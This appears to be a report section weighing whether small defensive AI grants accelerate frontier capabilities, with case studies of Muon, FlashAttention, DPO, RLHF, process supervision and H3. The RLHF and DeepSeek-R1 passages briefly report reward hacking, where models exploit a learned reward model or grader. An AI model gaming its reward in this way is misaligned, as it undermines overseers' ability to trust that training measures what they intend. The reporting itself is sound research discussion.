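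Parfit first thought that cases like this might require people to consider what they do together. He withdrew that claim in a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". It is enough for each person to count all the expected effects of their own act. Funders can likewise judge grants one at a time if they count the harm each grant does to every other protection.

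How the total compares with the benefit depends on the portfolio. If each grant brings a neglected protection forward by six months, 19 days is a small loss, even with every factor at 1. If companies would soon have built the same tools anyway, and each grant gains only a month, losing 19 days cancels more than half of the benefit.

A funder can also reduce the total by considering each project's φ. Suppose 50 of the thousand projects are entirely relevant to general capability (φ = 1) and the other 950 have a φ of 0.01. With λ and *q* at 1, the whole portfolio brings the frontier forward by about 27 hours, and the 50 projects account for 84 per cent of that. Reviewing those 50 carefully would be more useful than applying a uniform rule to all thousand.

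### If the grant is too small to harm, is it too small to help?

The budget-share argument invites an awkward reply. If frontier money swamps the grant's effect on capabilities, it may swamp the defensive effect too.

The reply works only if the grant is divided by the same total spending in both cases. Let *D* be total annual spending on one protection, such as a tool for repairing the software in water-treatment plants. If progress on the tool follows the same kind of equation, the grant brings it forward by about λ*g*/*D* years. With λ = 1 and *D* = $10 million, a $1 million grant brings it forward by about five weeks. The same grant brings the frontier forward by at most 28 minutes if *q* is 1, so the defensive effect is about 1,900 times as large.

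If λ and *q* are the same for both kinds of work, the ratio of the defensive effect to the capability effect is *S*/(φ*D*), whether the grant is $100,000 or $10 million. The ratio is higher when few others pay for defensive work and little of that work is relevant to general capability.

Some defensive fields are no longer neglected. OpenAI wants defenders to use $1 billion of subsidised access and support within six months. If *D* for AI software repair in general is at least $1 billion a year, a $1 million grant brings the field forward by less than nine hours. This comparison is rough, since much of OpenAI's money pays for using existing models rather than building new tools. But a funder who wants to support general-purpose software repair should take the symmetry objection seriously.

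### Swamping by markets and better models

A defensive grant could make little difference even if current spending didn't dwarf it. In its second appendix, Forethought describes three ways this could happen to an outside investment in a useful application. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. The grant may replace work that the market would otherwise have paid for, so progress returns to its old path when the funding stops. Or AI may become so good at building such tools that anyone could reproduce the project later for almost nothing.

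That last possibility limits how much time a grant can gain. If a project takes four months to build a repair tool, and general models will be able to do the same job in ten months, defenders get at most six months of benefit. Faster frontier progress shortens that window. A tool can also become obsolete before it is ready, as older automated translation systems did when deep learning arrived.

Forethought thinks the work can still be worthwhile despite these problems, because even a short-lived gain can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. For example, it might let defenders repair a widely used program just before attackers get a model that can break into it. The market might also take a year or two to adjust, and an early gain may make further progress easier in the meantime.

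Funders can also choose applications where swamping is weaker. Forethought suggests applications that the market rewards poorly, and work that is slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments that depend on slow biological processes. A wastewater surveillance network seems to fit both descriptions, because it benefits people who never pay for it and a better language model cannot make a virus grow faster in a laboratory.

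This answers the symmetry objection well, but only for particular applications, and it doesn't support small grants in general. It also doesn't address the risk that a grant in a neglected area helps attackers too.

Forethought also suggests that projects might avoid becoming obsolete by curating high-quality datasets instead of building software around one particular model. A good dataset is likely to remain useful when the models change, but for the same reason it may be useful to a lab training a new one. For instance, a collection of software flaws and tested repairs could help defenders for years, but a lab could also use it to train a model to write better code. Choosing the dataset over the model-specific tool may therefore raise φ as well as the benefit.

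## Can a cheap project find a technique that frontier labs adopt?

To bring the frontier forward by a week, a $1 million grant would have to produce as much progress as about $360 million of spending at OpenAI. A better training method might do that. A method that cuts training costs by 10 per cent saves $100 million on a $1 billion training run, however little it cost to find.

Small groups have found techniques that frontier labs later adopted. The best-documented recent case is Muon, a training method from a few researchers. They developed it in 2024 using a language model less than a ten-thousandth the size of the largest models developers now train with it.

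### What Muon does

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that changes a model's weights after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan and several collaborators devised it for an online contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, when most developers of large language models were using an optimizer called AdamW. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, until it predicts text to a fixed standard, and the shortest time wins. The starting code took 45 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

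Muon made the training 35 per cent faster in October 2024, which set a record. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. The record has since fallen to about 2.2 minutes, partly through refinements to the optimizer that varunneal describes.

These experiments were cheap. PyPI's *Muon optimizer* lists a training run that matched GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019, for $175 of computing time. The run took ten hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. The Muon run therefore cost about $2.19 per chip-hour, and at that price one attempt at the original speedrun would cost $13. The researchers' time was worth far more, but a small grant would probably have covered the whole effort.

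Training produces a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error. AdamW sets the size of each weight's change separately, using that weight's own past gradients. Muon instead works on whole matrices, the rectangular grids that hold most of a model's weights. Each update has three steps:

1. Add the new gradient to a running total *M*, in which older gradients gradually fade.
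2. Break *M* down into independent directions of change, each with its own strength, and set every strength to about 1.
3. Multiply the result by a small step size and subtract it from the weights.

In mathematical notation, step 2 writes *M* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, and replaces *M* with *UV*ᵀ. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another has a strength of 0.1, a plain update would move the weights a hundred times as far in the stronger direction, while Muon moves them equally far in both. The developers of PyTorch, a software library for training models, explain that this helps because a few strong directions usually dominate a language model's gradients and obscure rarer directions that matter.

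Finding *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates them by repeating a short formula five times. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which the chips do very quickly. The strengths end up between roughly 0.7 and 1.3, which is close enough in practice, and the extra arithmetic is less than 1 per cent of the total.

### From a contest entry to trillion-parameter models

At first nobody knew whether Muon would work on large models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried it and found that its advantage shrank as the models grew. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that some weights kept growing until they risked exceeding the range that the computer's number format handles precisely. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of the updates to the shape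 of each matrix. Muon then matched AdamW using about 52 per cent of the computation AdamW needed. Moonshot used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and published the code.

Training even larger models exposed another problem. A language model computes scores that determine how strongly tokens influence one another. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, these scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a fix that shrinks the weights producing these scores whenever a score exceeds 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in its error.

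Moonshot was also lucky, according to *Dion3* (2026), because older versions of the standard training software stored data in a way that suited Muon, and because Kimi K2's design kept most of its matrices small. Jordan's group developed the idea for very little money, but a much richer company paid to make it work at scale. The ratio of benefit to cost looks less impressive when Moonshot's engineering is included.

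Other developers later used Muon to train large models, including GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, according to PyTorch's developers. PyTorch now includes the optimizer, with a setting for Moonshot's version, and NVIDIA has measured very little loss of training speed compared with AdamW. These organisations all publish their methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they adopted Muon or already had something as good.

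### How much time is a better optimizer worth?

Moonshot's figure of 52 per cent may be too optimistic. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, carefully tuning each one. Many earlier comparisons had tuned AdamW less carefully than its rivals. With equal tuning, claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models, according to fzliu's *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW*. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which tested larger models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. It also kept improving when each update used more text, while AdamW did not.

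The formula ln(1 + *g*)/*k* converts an efficiency gain *g* into time, where *k* is the field's existing rate of improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites another estimate, that the computing power behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a 12-fold improvement each year. At that pace, the gain Moonshot measured equals about three months of progress, and a 1.1-fold gain equals two weeks.

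Both figures are probably too high. They assume that every frontier lab switched at once and that none would have found an equivalent, and they would be lower if the field now improves faster than 12-fold a year. But two weeks is about 700 times the 28 minutes by which a $1 million grant would advance the field if its effect were proportional to its size. Even if Muon's estimated effect is heavily discounted, it contradicts premise 4 of the budget-share argument.

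### FlashAttention and Direct Preference Optimization

Two earlier methods from university groups also spread quickly. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) sped up attention, the operation in which a language model compares each token with the others. For *n* tokens, the usual program fills a table of *n*² scores, writes it to the chip's main memory and reads it back. Moving the numbers takes longer than calculating them. FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory, keeping running totals so it never stores the whole table. The results are the same apart from rounding, so a lab could adopt it without worrying about harm to its model. It trained a GPT-2 model up to three times as fast as a widely used alternative did.

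Barnett estimates that the published FlashAttention experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, on hardware equivalent to about eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the experiments took about 1,400 chip-hours, which would cost $2,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Barnett lists FlashAttention among the methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Later versions took more people and closer ties to industry, and researchers from Nvidia and Meta helped write the third, in 2024.

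The other method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), simplifies RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the main model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Given a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋ to the same question, DPO adjusts the model π to minimise

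−log σ( β log[π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)] − β log[π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the model should stay close to the copy. In words, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The largest model in the original experiments had about 6 billion parameters. A year later Meta used DPO on Llama 3, including the 405-billion-parameter version, and reported that DPO needed less computing power than the reinforcement learning it had tried. Reinforcement learning has since become more important again, especially for tasks with answers a computer can check, and Moonshot used it to finish training Kimi K2. DPO's effect is hard to estimate in days because it simplified and reduced the computing power needed for one stage of training, which used a small part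 of the total at the time.

All three groups set out to improve how people train or run models, and none of their projects was defensive. The projects are therefore better evidence of what a small budget can achieve than of what a typical defensive grant will achieve.

### Most of the measured progress came from two changes

Examples like Muon can suggest that AI advances through a steady supply of low-cost techniques. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to work out which methods were responsible.

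Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so a new technique may add less to a model that already uses several others. When the researchers included published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, the total gain was still below 100 times.

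Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. By extrapolating to the computing power of 2023 models, the researchers estimated that the switch to Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which Google DeepMind published in 2022 as the Chinchilla scaling laws, multiplied it by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

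That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ho and colleagues had fitted curves to published results to look for methods whose advantage grows with scale, and found little sign of them. The measure counts only arithmetic during the main stage of training, so it misses FlashAttention, which saves time rather than arithmetic, and DPO, which is used in a later stage.

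Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models, but suggest a different reason. Labs may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and researchers with few chips might have found other methods. They also describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. In this case, once *A* is larger than *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until *T* increases, so a discovery funded by a grant might not improve capability until a new data centre is built.

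Most individual improvements were small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of those that work equally well at every scale improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. But when efficiency improves 12-fold a year, a factor of 1.23 is enough to bring the frontier forward by a month. A cheap project could therefore have an effect far beyond its budget without finding anything as important as the Transformer.

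### What it costs to find a new method

A method that is useful mainly at large scale can still be cheap to invent. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Google's researchers ran them on one machine with eight chips, which could have finished them in about two weeks at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The Chinchilla result was much more expensive because DeepMind had to train more than 400 models to get it.

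A method that frontier labs would adopt can be harder to recognise than to invent. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models at two sizes. Methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. It seemed to offer little in 2019 because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory, but it later became important. Researchers on a small project could therefore publish a valuable method without realising its value, and a funder reading their results would not realise it either.

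Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 is the broadest evidence on cost. About half the methods would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $153,000 at $2.19 an hour each, which many grants could cover. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently.

However, among methods that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If current trends continue until 2028, the typical new method will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which would cost $1.6 million a month to rent. Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, leaving out earlier failed attempts and later large-scale tests.

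Cheap projects still produce candidates for adoption. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) changes how weight decay works in Muon, using only a few lines of code. With the change, a model with about 930 million parameters reached the same accuracy in 30 per cent fewer steps. Apte works at the bank JPMorganChase rather than at an AI lab. The result would be valuable if it held for frontier models, but it comes from models of the size at which Muon's own advantage looked large before Moonshot had trouble using it on larger ones.

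AI agents may also make the search cheaper. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a version of the speedrun in which they could change little except the optimizer and its settings. The agents cut the human record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a 2 per cent improvement. They used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, the size of a small grant. They were good at adjusting and combining known methods but struggled to produce new ideas. A frontier lab can run the same search with far more chips.

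### Nobody has counted the failures

Muon, FlashAttention and DPO are well known because they worked. Judging a small project's chances from them would be survivorship bias, because their histories don't show how many similar projects failed. Published successes are also an unreliable guide. Jordan, whom varunneal quotes, sees no relationship between publishing good-looking results about a new optimizer and whether the optimizer actually works.

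A base rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and nobody seems to have counted the attempts. Barnett's catalogue covers about a decade, and about 18 of its methods would have fitted on eight H100s, so roughly two such methods a year reached those models. If 2,000 small projects a year tried to improve how developers train models, about 1 in 1,000 succeeded. The 2,000 is an invented figure, and the rate would be 1 in 100 with 200 projects or 1 in 10,000 with 20,000. Closed labs may also have adopted methods that are not in the catalogue.

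These would be the odds for projects trying to find a new training method. A defensive project that runs an existing model on old code never tests one, so its chance of discovering one must be much lower.

### What a 1 in 1,000 chance is worth

Suppose a $1 million project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that brings the frontier forward by a month, and otherwise has no effect. A month is about 43,000 minutes, so the expected effect is 43 minutes. That is more than the 28 minutes estimated from the project's cost as a share of OpenAI's research spending. The table shows how the expected effect changes with different guesses about the chance and size of a discovery.

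| Chance of success | Worth a week | Worth a month | Worth three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 7 hours 12 minutes | 21 hours 36 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes | 43 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |

The project's effect has what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that a rare, extreme result accounts for most or all of the average. Experience is a poor guide to this kind of risk. A funder who makes 200 grants like this has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing a discovery, and may conclude that the risk is zero. Over a thousand grants, the chance of at least one discovery is 63 per cent.

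The 43-minute estimate is less alarming when compared with research at frontier labs, where a few successes also produce most of the progress. The 28-minute estimate already averages over OpenAI's successes and failures. At $19 billion a year, a month of progress costs OpenAI about $1.6 billion. If each million dollars spent on small projects had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a month of progress, they would produce a month for every $1 billion on average. That would make them about one and a half times as productive per dollar as OpenAI, or about four times as productive as the labs together if the labs spend $50 billion a year on research. The 43 and 28 minutes are alternative estimates of the same effect, so a funder who added them would count the same progress twice.

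A critic who thinks small grants typically matter a great deal has to assume much better odds. A $1 million project would need almost a 1 in 4 chance of finding a method that advances the frontier by a month to bring it forward by a week on average, and that seems far too high for almost any grant. For ordinary defensive work, though, even a tiny chance of such a discovery can add more expected progress than the budget-share estimate. That estimate was 1.4 minutes with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, and a 1 in 31,000 chance of a month-sized discovery would match it.

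### Are small teams and small grants unusually productive?

Research on innovation gives some reason to think that small projects do better per dollar than large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They rated a work as disruptive when later works cited it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests it had replaced that earlier work. Small teams produced more disruptive work, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. Muon fits that pattern, since a handful of people proposed it and a company made it work at scale. But citations do not measure how much a technology improved, and a small team is not always cheap, since five people at a frontier lab may use more computing power than an entire university.

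Myers and Lanahan (2022) provide evidence more relevant to funders in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, which studies grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Because only some states add their own money to these grants, the researchers could compare areas of technology that received different amounts of funding for reasons unrelated to their promise. For every patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced about three more because of the grants.

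If AI research worked the same way, and the 28 minutes counted only what the recipient achieved directly, including what others achieved as a result would raise the figure to just under two hours. That increase is large, but far below the factor of 360 needed to reach a week. The comparison is loose, since AI researchers can copy published code in a day and seldom wait for patents. Many of the extra patents were also in quite different areas of technology from those the grants were meant to support. Similarly, φ describes what a project itself works on, so even when it is low, other people may use the results to train general models.

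## Has safety or defensive research improved capabilities before?

Muon, FlashAttention and DPO all came from people who were trying to improve AI. Companies have also used research with a protective aim in commercial products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Estimates of how much RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI progress range from a few days to almost four months.

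### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages do. Developers use RLHF to change this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
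3. The first model writes more answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives an answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). Developers usually train it so that the chance of a person preferring *y*₁ to *y*₂ is σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one answer scores two points more than another, people should prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. In step 3, training maximises

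average *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π₀, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough training, the main model may find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes this happening with a reward model for helpfulness and warns that it can make the main model worse at complex reasoning. RLHF can therefore reduce capability as well as increase it.

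### What its developers wanted

For Christiano, RLHF was a way to show that training a model on expensive human judgements could work. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. His goal was to study harder methods that also rely on this kind of training, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge answers they could not check alone.

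A mid-2017 prototype with a language model did not look promising enough to scale up, and a larger team at OpenAI did not finish its first language-model project until 2019. Colleagues later adapted the method for OpenAI's products. All of this happened inside a frontier lab, with its engineers and models, so it is weak evidence about what an outside team with a small grant would achieve.

The safety benefit may also have come later than Christiano hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models as capable as GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later ones. Christiano finds this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models.

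### Did RLHF speed up AI by days or by months?

The dispute is largely about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The critic who credited it with $10 billion of extra investment thinks RLHF was practically the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older model that attracted far less attention.

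Christiano replies that the underlying model had also improved, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thinks training it to imitate good sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano describes the difference as real but modest. One commenter, however, found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue and ChatGPT much better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the newer models may have had better data and because text-davinci-002 had learned from answers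 that human reviewers rated highly, which some people would also call RLHF.

The critic also took the bad behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in early 2023 as a sign that a commercial chatbot needs RLHF. This argument relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

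The two sides came closer when they used numbers. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because companies would spend much of the extra money on building general AI rather than on applications. The critic also gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF would account for at least four to eight of those weeks.

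Christiano's estimate for work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 is much lower, at a few tenths of a per cent of the progress in that period, or perhaps a few days' worth. The estimate covers early language-model training as well as RLHF, and Christiano calls it a wild guess.

Christiano's estimate of a few days is far more than the 28 minutes for a $1 million grant, but frontier labs spent much less then than they do now. Suppose, for illustration, that they spent $1 billion a year on research and the RLHF work cost $10 million in total. If effects were proportional to spending, the work would have brought the frontier forward by more than three and a half days. Christiano's estimate is therefore compatible with premise 4 of the budget-share argument. The critic's estimate is about 8 to 15 times the proportional effect on those figures.

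Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejects both claims. He says that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it later, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. That again means comparing *a* with *b*, whereas the argument about ChatGPT concerns only *b*.

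RLHF probably affected AI progress mainly by making models more useful, which attracted users and investment. Unlike Muon, it did not make training cheaper. Christiano thinks the stronger criticism of safety researchers is that some of them helped train large language models. They did that deliberately, so any acceleration that followed was not a side effect of safety research.

### Supervising each step of reasoning

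OpenAI claimed that process supervision produced both a safety benefit and a capability gain in the same experiment. Developers can train a reward model for mathematics using only whether each final answer is right, which is called outcome supervision. This sometimes rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In process supervision, people mark each step of the reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a 95 per cent probability for each step would score about 60 per cent.

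To test the reward model, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one it scored highest. This method solved 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, process supervision reached 72.9 per cent and outcome supervision 63.8 per cent. The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison on smaller models, and process supervision did better again.

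The safety argument is that process supervision directly rewards reasoning people approved and makes the reasoning easier to follow. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues reported a "negative alignment tax" because their method improved performance. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* (2023) announced both the safety and performance benefits. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* pointed out that the experiments measured only capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

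This capability gain also probably was not a side effect. In a talk for OpenAI's forum, Lightman described working on the company's MathGen team, and the paper's stated aim was to train more reliable models for multi-step reasoning. The project also depended on GPT-4 and a large labelling effort, which few small grants could have paid for. An earlier study by Uesato and others, which used less human feedback and easier problems, found that the two kinds of supervision performed about equally well.

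The paper's later influence is harder to establish. OpenAI lists three of its primary authors, Lightman, Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe, as foundational contributors to o1, its first reasoning model. This overlap in staff doesn't show that o1 used the paper's method. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls that a model trained with the o1 method outscored all the "bespoke systems" the team had built for mathematics. Those systems may have included the process-supervised reward model, in which case o1 replaced it rather than building on it.

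DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, and a model will learn to exploit a learned grader. The first version of R1, R1-Zero, instead learned successfully from simple rules that checked the final answer and its format, a method closer to outcome supervision.

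DeepSeek also accepted a small alignment tax. It added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier for people to read but slightly reduced performance.

Process supervision is still used, often as one part of a larger system. *VeriGate* (2026) says process reward models help other models learn more efficiently, but warns against using them as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with automatic checks at each step. *BioPRM* (2026) applies process supervision to biological laboratory protocols and cites versions for science and medicine. A system that finds mistakes in protocols could make legitimate experiments more reliable, but it could also help someone trying to make a pathogen, even if it doesn't advance frontier models.

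### Could cyber defence do the same?

A computer can check a software repair, just as it can check answers to the mathematics problems used to train R1. It tests whether the repair blocks the attack and passes the program's other tests. A collection of flaws and tested repairs could therefore also serve as training exercises for a general coding model.

That route is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a case. No published account appears to credit a system from DARPA's competition with improving a frontier model. So far, existing models have more clearly helped defensive work. For example, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used one to find flaws.

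The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that cyber defence has had no effect on AI capabilities. Labs rarely disclose what they train on, and a public set of exercises could influence several models without anyone announcing it.

### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. In 2022 Olsson and others at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". Olsson and others argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

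Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to design H3, a new layer for language models. They wanted to improve state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. These models need less computation on long texts than Transformers do, but they were worse at language.

Fu and colleagues tested two existing state space models on a simple induction task, in which a model had to recall the token that followed a special marker. One scored 35.6 per cent and the other 6.8 per cent, while an attention model scored 100 per cent. A second, similar task required the models to remember several pairs of symbols. The researchers concluded from the failures that the existing designs were bad at remembering particular tokens and at comparing tokens across the text. They gave H3 one component that stores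 recent tokens, another that remembers over the whole text, and multiplications that compare the stored tokens with new ones. H3 scored 100 per cent on the first task and 99.8 per cent on the second.

H3 also predicted ordinary text better than the older state space models. This was measured by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are more accurate. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 or more for the older models and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer with 19.6. The largest hybrids, with 2.7 billion parameters, could generate text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers.

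Interpretability's influence on H3's design is well documented. The paper cites Olsson's work as the reason for choosing the tasks, and the blog post *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) also describes using simple synthetic languages to guide the design. But interpretability does not deserve all the credit, because H3 needed a separate algorithm to run fast on modern chips, and that algorithm drew on the same approach to chip memory as FlashAttention. The paper also does not show that H3 improved any frontier model, so any such effect remains conjecture.

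H3 is the closest of these cases to a small outside project, because university researchers designed it. It shows that outsiders can turn a published safety finding into a capability improvement. But the finding came from research at Anthropic, so the case doesn't show that a small safety grant would have produced it.

Soon after H3 appeared, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that he knew of no leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. Another participant in the discussion cited H3 as a sign that this might change. Christiano thought that work revealing what models actually do internally was especially likely to affect capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, also safety researchers, argued that whether to publish such work depends on how much it helps safety compared with capabilities. They suggested showing the riskier findings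 to a few trusted people first.

### A rule against capability externalities

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside want safety researchers to choose work that improves safety while adding as little as possible to general capability. Under their rule, researchers should not advance a general capability in the hope that it will reduce risk later.

Hendrycks counts improvements in reasoning, planning, prediction and efficiency among general capabilities, but not everything that makes AI more valuable. For example, making a model more truthful involves improving its accuracy, which is a capability, as well as its honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true) and calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence), which are safety properties. A researcher can follow the rule by working on honesty and calibration but not accuracy.

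Christiano objects that companies hold back many AI products for being unreliable, so almost any safety work that fixes a practical problem makes AI more valuable. The definition matters for RLHF, which had a small externality by Hendrycks's measure if it mostly made existing abilities easier to use, even if it attracted billions of dollars. Hendrycks accepts that safety improvements can have commercial value, but thinks this effect is very small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities.

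They also disagree about how to weigh the two effects. Christiano would judge a project by

safety progress − *X* × acceleration

where *X* is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of acceleration. The second project is better whenever *X* is less than 9. A rule that looks only at the ratio of safety to capability would favour the first project however small *X* is.

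Christiano also thinks the total acceleration is small. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he expects they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent, or under four days a year. Adding 10 per cent more capability researchers would speed it up by perhaps 3 per cent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3 for researchers alone. These figures are rough estimates.

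### What "Safetywashing" measured

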